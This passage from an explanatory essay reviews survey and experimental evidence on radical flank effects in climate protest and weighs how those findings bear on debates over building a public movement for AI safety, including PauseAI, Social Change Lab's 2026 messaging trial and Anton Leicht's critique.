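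The awareness measure was also poor. After the blockades, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, up from 87%, but in the same survey around 60% said they had heard of an organisation the researchers had invented. A reader worried that the answers reflected a wish to seem well informed. Measuring the change between surveys removes the effect of that wish if it is constant, but not if the first survey made some people more eager to sound knowledgeable in the second. The policy result is less reassuring on this point, because the policy questions came before the descriptions of the two groups, while the questions on awareness and support came after. Social Change Lab also acknowledged that showing people the two groups side by side may have sharpened the contrast between them.

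The researchers also noticed signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policy among people who did not identify with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear in comparisons between different people (p < 0.001). A reader who works in economics objected that such comparisons are not evidence of an effect, because people who know more about climate groups differ in many other ways. Özden agreed and said that the causal evidence was in the changes over time, where the pattern was weaker and not significant (p = 0.14). The survey therefore gives a reason to look for a backfire among sceptics, but does not demonstrate one.

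Even a real gain in support for Friends of the Earth might do little for the climate. The study followed one moderate group for about two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a Friends of the Earth petition, donate to it or attend its events. Özden suggested that the choice of target mattered, since willingness to act had risen in April, when activists blockaded oil depots rather than commuters. But the April rise was marginal, and the two projects used different questions and samples, so the comparison is weak evidence.

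### What experiments find

Experiments solve the problem of assignment because the researcher randomly decides who reads about which protest. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma*, recruiting Americans online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The protests concerned causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less if its protesters used extreme tactics. In five, they also supported the cause less, which is a backfire in the strict sense. Readers thought the actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement and identified with it less. The dilemma is that the same actions can also win attention and put pressure on institutions.

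Two of the same researchers, Willer and Feinberg, then worked with Simpson on the radical flank experiments, which had 2,772 participants. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda independently, and kept the description of the second, moderate group the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the radical activists blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on meat lorries. In the climate experiment, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

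Simpson and colleagues found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group. That support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, on animal rights, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the second. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical agenda without radical tactics made almost no difference. In the animal rights experiment, however, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained.

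In both sets of experiments, extreme tactics damaged the group that used them, and the spring survey found the same dislike of Just Stop Oil. However, Simpson and colleagues found no fall in support for climate policy, even after stone-throwing, whereas *The activist's dilemma* reports a fall in support for the cause in five experiments out of six. One difference is that every participant in the radical flank experiments also read about a moderate group, which may have reminded them that the cause had respectable supporters. Simpson and colleagues warned that their design favoured a positive result, since reading about the two groups in quick succession makes the contrast between them stark. The M25 survey has the same weakness and shares an author with the experiments, so it is not entirely independent confirmation.

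A much larger experiment did not reproduce the flank effect. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, 8,001 French people either read about one of four actions (a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure) or were in a control group. The more extreme the action, the less they supported the activists and policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the less willing they were to join the climate movement. Support for a more moderate group did not rise. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against relying on disruption to help moderates, because the experiment was large and concerned climate protest in Europe.

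Other recent experiments found less evidence of harm to the protesters' cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disliked obstructive climate protests, but that the protests did not significantly affect support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study by Nylund and colleagues, who asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain to read about either a rally or a blockade with spray paint. The extreme protests alienated readers from the activists, but the study found no evidence that they harmed the wider movement.

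*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) suggests why laboratory and field results differ. Most of the negative findings come from experiments with fictional groups, which capture a first reaction, whereas real audiences encounter the same activists repeatedly and their annoyance may fade. A survey may also find no backfire simply because respondents saw little new information. When 87% of people say they have already heard of a group, one more week of news about it is a weak treatment.

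Their own study followed German news coverage of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. They used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments. For every ten additional articles about Last Generation in the previous month, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. The articles showed a positive flank effect, but mainly because heavy coverage of Fridays for Future was associated with declining support for it, while coverage of Last Generation was not. None of the positive effects lasted over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the split between outlets resembles the tentative polarisation in the M25 survey. The split does not fit the American experiments, in which prior ideology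 or party made little difference.

Berglund and colleagues judge that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent". That seems fair for the M25 study, given how small its coefficients are.

### Insulate Britain and the attention paid to an issue

Disruption might still help a cause by drawing public attention to the issue, whichever side people take. The usual British example is Insulate Britain, a group that obstructed traffic in September 2021 to demand better home insulation. Berglund and colleagues say it increased attention to insulation, citing a 2022 article in *The Conversation* by one of them, Colin Davis. The demand was specific and had been obscure, so attention had plenty of room to grow. Social Change Lab drew a similar lesson from its spring surveys. Concern about climate change was already high in Britain, so protesters might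 do better to publicise neglected issues than to raise concern in general.

It is hard to credit Just Stop Oil with the rise in press coverage of oil and gas licences in 2023. The number of British newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences went from 106 in March to 1,304 in August, following a surge in articles about the group. But the Conservative government and the Labour opposition were arguing over new licences that summer, which would have produced coverage anyway. In the months when Just Stop Oil got the most attention, articles focused on the group itself, and coverage of licences did not keep pace. In a small survey in late July 2023, 83% of 250 respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

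Attention did not bring agreement either. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Most of the change was among Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments about energy security, since so few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. By February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again, by about as much as before the argument began.

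## How the findings entered the argument over AI protests

The 2022 review reached organisers of AI protests partly through Michael Dickens, who had donated to PauseAI US before he checked the review. PauseAI US is the American branch of PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 that holds lawful protests against the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, replied to Dickens that she would not have given the studies much weight whether they had found little effect or a huge one. She trusted her own model of how protest works and thought the evidence "should only tweak it".

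Elmore doubted that anyone could control for enough variables with so few historical cases. She also thought the studies defined success too narrowly, because a protest can make a position respectable without changing any votes. She had taken up protest because it expressed a mood missing from discussions of AI safety, and because showing up in person is a sign of commitment that is hard to get from people. She compared protest to persuasive writing, which everyone has seen work at some point, though there might be little evidence that it generally achieves its aims.

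Her scepticism is at least consistent, since she would have discounted favourable findings too. But if the benefits are as diffuse as she thinks, she has no obvious way to find out if the protests aren't working. She acknowledged that she may have emphasised those benefits too much. Dickens answered that the studies' one practical lesson was that nonviolence works better than violence, and that her group was already following it.

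Other PauseAI organisers have also made their case without Social Change Lab's figures. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US argues that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn this popularity into action. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. That campaign took two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery itself. Transformer points out that this would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

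A PauseAI member who defended protest online relied on an argument from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, that when onlookers support a cause but can't stand the protesters' methods, only their support for the cause matters. A reader objected that people might have supported the cause before the protest, and that the protest might have reduced their support, citing an early version of *The activist's dilemma*. The member replied that one of the paper's experiments concerned Donald Trump, on whom opinion is polarised, whereas support for action on AI risk is broad but lukewarm. Social Change Lab's spring 2022 surveys would have been a better answer, because they measured support for climate policy before and after the protests.

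The group's own staff have applied its findings to AI more directly. Cathy Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank can raise the salience of a topic so that "all boats rise", or can tarnish a whole movement, particularly if people turn violent. Her example of the first was Insulate Britain, whose road blockades drew attention to home insulation. According to the article, the moderate groups that followed won real changes in policy. There is better evidence that the blockades drew attention than that the moderate groups changed policy, since soaring energy bills also gave the government a reason to insulate homes.

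### Social Change Lab's case for an AI movement

Social Change Lab began publishing on AI in 2025. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) criticised existing advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". They argued that social movements might suit AI particularly well because the technology is developing fast and unpredictably. They also argued that a movement could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. According to a summary of the report, civil society work on AI safety receives less than 0.1% of global AI funding, and the groups doing it are few, mostly based in rich countries, and split between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with extinction.

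The insiders could point to some successes. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. These reversals are a reason to build public pressure that can protect a policy after it passes, though they don't show that a movement would have prevented either reversal.

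In June 2025 Social Change Lab made its case to activists in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article in Waging Nonviolence. The article names five ingredients that "consistently determine" whether a movement takes off: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling narrative, resources and political opportunities. It argues that AI was short of most of them, as people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them and nothing comparable to the Chernobyl disaster had happened. It also cites scattered examples of resistance, including the 2023 Hollywood strikes and the protests by Google employees that led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone warfare.

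The article's examples of full movements are successes such as Fridays for Future. Showing that the five ingredients determine the outcome would also require examples of campaigns that had them and failed. Social Change Lab's next research plan also selected movements by outcome, which Jacob had criticised in the 2022 report. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the group planned to draw lessons from past movements on nuclear power, genetically modified crops and biotechnology that had "successfully mobilized".

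In its proposal, the group asked for $52,750, mostly for a researcher's salary. It wanted to find out why majorities tell pollsters they worry about AI but few people join campaigns about it. It promised to produce results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, advise at least two large advocacy organisations and brief at least five major funders. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise people outside it. The group had raised about $240,000 the previous year, and its donors included Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest.

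### What the March 2026 trial measured

The programme's main result so far comes from a trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The researchers registered the trial in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. They then ranked the harms on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58, damage to human relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14.

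The index appears to rate each message relative to the strongest one, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. A relative index can also make a small difference look large. If the scores are proportional to how far each text raised willingness to act on a seven-point scale, the same scores could mean that the environmental text raised it by half a point and the extinction text by 0.07, a gap that should matter to campaigners. They could also mean increases of only 0.05 and 0.007, in which case neither text made a practical difference.

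More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of commitment than an answer on a scale. But this figure combines the readers of all the texts, so it shows that many Britons will sign such a petition when asked, not that reading about a particular harm persuaded them to.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. The trial randomised the harms, not the emotions, so angry readers may already have been more inclined to act. The timing may also have mattered, because anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, peaked.

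In a separate test of messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found that existential risk mobilised people least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. Jobs and children mobilised people most in their test, whereas job loss scored little more than half as much as environmental harm in the British trial. Campaigners therefore have better grounds for dropping extinction as an opening message than for choosing its replacement.

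Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, which covers Social Change Lab's research, puts a different harm first. It reports that autonomous weapons are more likely than any other issue to make people see AI as threatening. This is compatible with the index if the researchers measured perceived threat separately from willingness to act, which seems the most likely explanation. A Briton may find autonomous weapons the most frightening use of AI but see no way to act against them, whereas they can object to a data centre when it seeks planning permission from the local council.

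The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter on opposition to AI, treats the two measures as one. It reports that AI warfare causes the most concern and is "therefore the most likely to prompt social movements and protest". The index does not support that inference, and Social Change Lab's later trial of messages about protest rights illustrates why. All five texts that Ostarek and colleagues tested improved attitudes to those rights, but only three made people more willing to act, and only one changed what people did, as measured by clicks. The text about corporate power improved attitudes the most but was not the one that raised clicks.

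Neither trial tested a protest. In the AI trial, people who had agreed to take a survey read a whole text without seeing a crowd, a hostile headline or an opponent's reply. A march about extinction might do better than a text, because it shows that other people take the danger seriously, or worse, because the marchers look odd. The trial can help an organiser decide what to put on a leaflet, but it can't help them decide whether to hold a march.

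### How small the protests are

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group called Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. Transformer estimated that 300 people attended at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. About three weeks after the London march, a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

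The London march did not pass the 2022 report's threshold of 1,000 active participants, but the campaign against frontier AI may well pass it if donors count as well as marchers. The march fell much further short of the Tea Party's average turnout of 0.16% of the population, which would be about 14,000 people in a city of London's size.

Elmore has said that in-person protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A lack of money may be another reason. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates is a former full-time organiser, and the post also appeals for donations.

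A third explanation is the message, and some commentators think events have supported Social Change Lab's trial on this point. Around the time of the London march, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The townspeople also had a local project to defeat and officials who could refuse it, while the marchers wanted several of the world's richest companies to stop what they were doing. Even with an equally moving message, the march would probably have drawn fewer people than the petition.

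The London organisers had already broadened the message. Pull the Plug, which a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped to set up, campaigns for citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Speakers talked about corporate power and creative work as well as extinction, and many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. The marchers whom the reporter asked about that week's widely reported dispute over military AI had not been following it. These responses fit the trial's ranking of the environment as a motive for action, but they are weak evidence because they come from a few conversations at one march, and one of the event's backers was a group organising data-centre protests that same weekend.

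### Leicht's case against building a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a movement's problems would begin when it broadened its message. He says most people who want AI regulated are not worried about losing control of it, so a movement large enough to matter would have to recruit people who care about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies, and unite them with very simple claims.

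Leicht expects safety advocates to lose control of a popular movement because what they need from government keeps changing. A campaign built two years earlier around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have been left with an unworkable demand. Experts can drop a policy when the technology moves on, but members of a popular movement tend to see this as betrayal. Members also can't see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction. He thinks the more popular causes inside the movement would eventually take it over, and politicians could satisfy it with rules that do little for safety.

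He also thinks a movement would damage two things safety advocates already have: public support that looks spontaneous, and the credibility of experts. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because they thought the opposition to it was genuine. If wealthy funders had been organising the opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Experts would lose credibility because few people know much about AI safety, so the most visible protesters would define it for everyone else. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, and he doubts it would if they shared funders.

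Social Change Lab's trial, which the group ran to help campaigners mobilise people, supports the first step of this argument. If extinction is the weakest motive for action, a mass movement will consist largely of people who joined for other reasons. The petition illustrates the next step, because participants who had read about different harms could all sign the same general demand for regulation, and a government could meet that demand without regulating frontier AI.

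The newcomers would not necessarily take over. De Simone describes PauseAI US as a big tent that accepts people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This partly answers Leicht, who compares AI safety unfavourably with the Brexit campaign, where a single large demand united people with very different motives. A pause is also a single large demand. It is less clear whether members would keep supporting a pause if the experts came to prefer something else, and Leicht's point about changing demands applies to PauseAI as much as to any other group.

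Rogers also sees the lack of a common aim as the main weakness. She told Transformer that the climate movement can tolerate many different tactics because everyone in it wants less warming, and she wondered whether the critics of AI could ever agree on one goal. She suggested that regular meetings between the groups might produce one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm such an alliance, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. Rogers thinks specialists underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects.

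Another reply is that staying out will not prevent AI from becoming a public issue. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. In the same article, Leicht conceded that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution. He proposes narrow organisations that each speak for one group on one issue, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child abuse images. His proposal is closer to the trial's findings than the dispute suggests, since it also starts with the harms that motivate people and does not use extinction to recruit them.

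### Polarisation and guilt by association

The objection to public involvement that Rogers takes most seriously is that AI would become a partisan issue. De Simone shares this worry. He told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States, that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs", and that PauseAI US therefore insists on bipartisan messaging. But a group controls only its own messages, and the harm that mobilised people most in the British trial may be the hardest to keep bipartisan. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) presents local opposition to data centres as a powerful new direction for climate action, and climate change is de Simone's example of an issue that became polarised.

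By the spring of 2026, the US parties had not split cleanly over AI. The Contentious Politics of AI Network describes the Democrats as increasingly the party opposed to data centres, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed halting their construction. But Florida's Republican governor had come out strongly against AI, and a Republican and a Democrat had jointly sponsored a Senate bill on data centres' energy costs. Social Change Lab's trial measured how Britons responded to texts, not how American voters respond when one party adopts a cause, so it does not settle whether a movement would change this.

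Leicht's fear of guilt by association was partly tested on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, but press reports still linked it to the attack. Transformer argues that political organising may prevent such attacks by giving angry people something else to do. It also notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. Neither point shows whether the attack reduced moderate organisations' influence.

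The research on radical flanks helps both sides less than they might hope. The M25 survey and the experiments by Simpson and colleagues presented radicals and moderates to people as separate groups, and Leicht expects that separation not to hold in AI safety. PauseAI also doesn't fit neatly as a radical flank, because its demand is radical but its tactics are lawful. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda without radical tactics had a negligible effect. If that result carries over to AI, PauseAI's marches would do little to damage the think tanks' reputation or to make them look reasonable by comparison.
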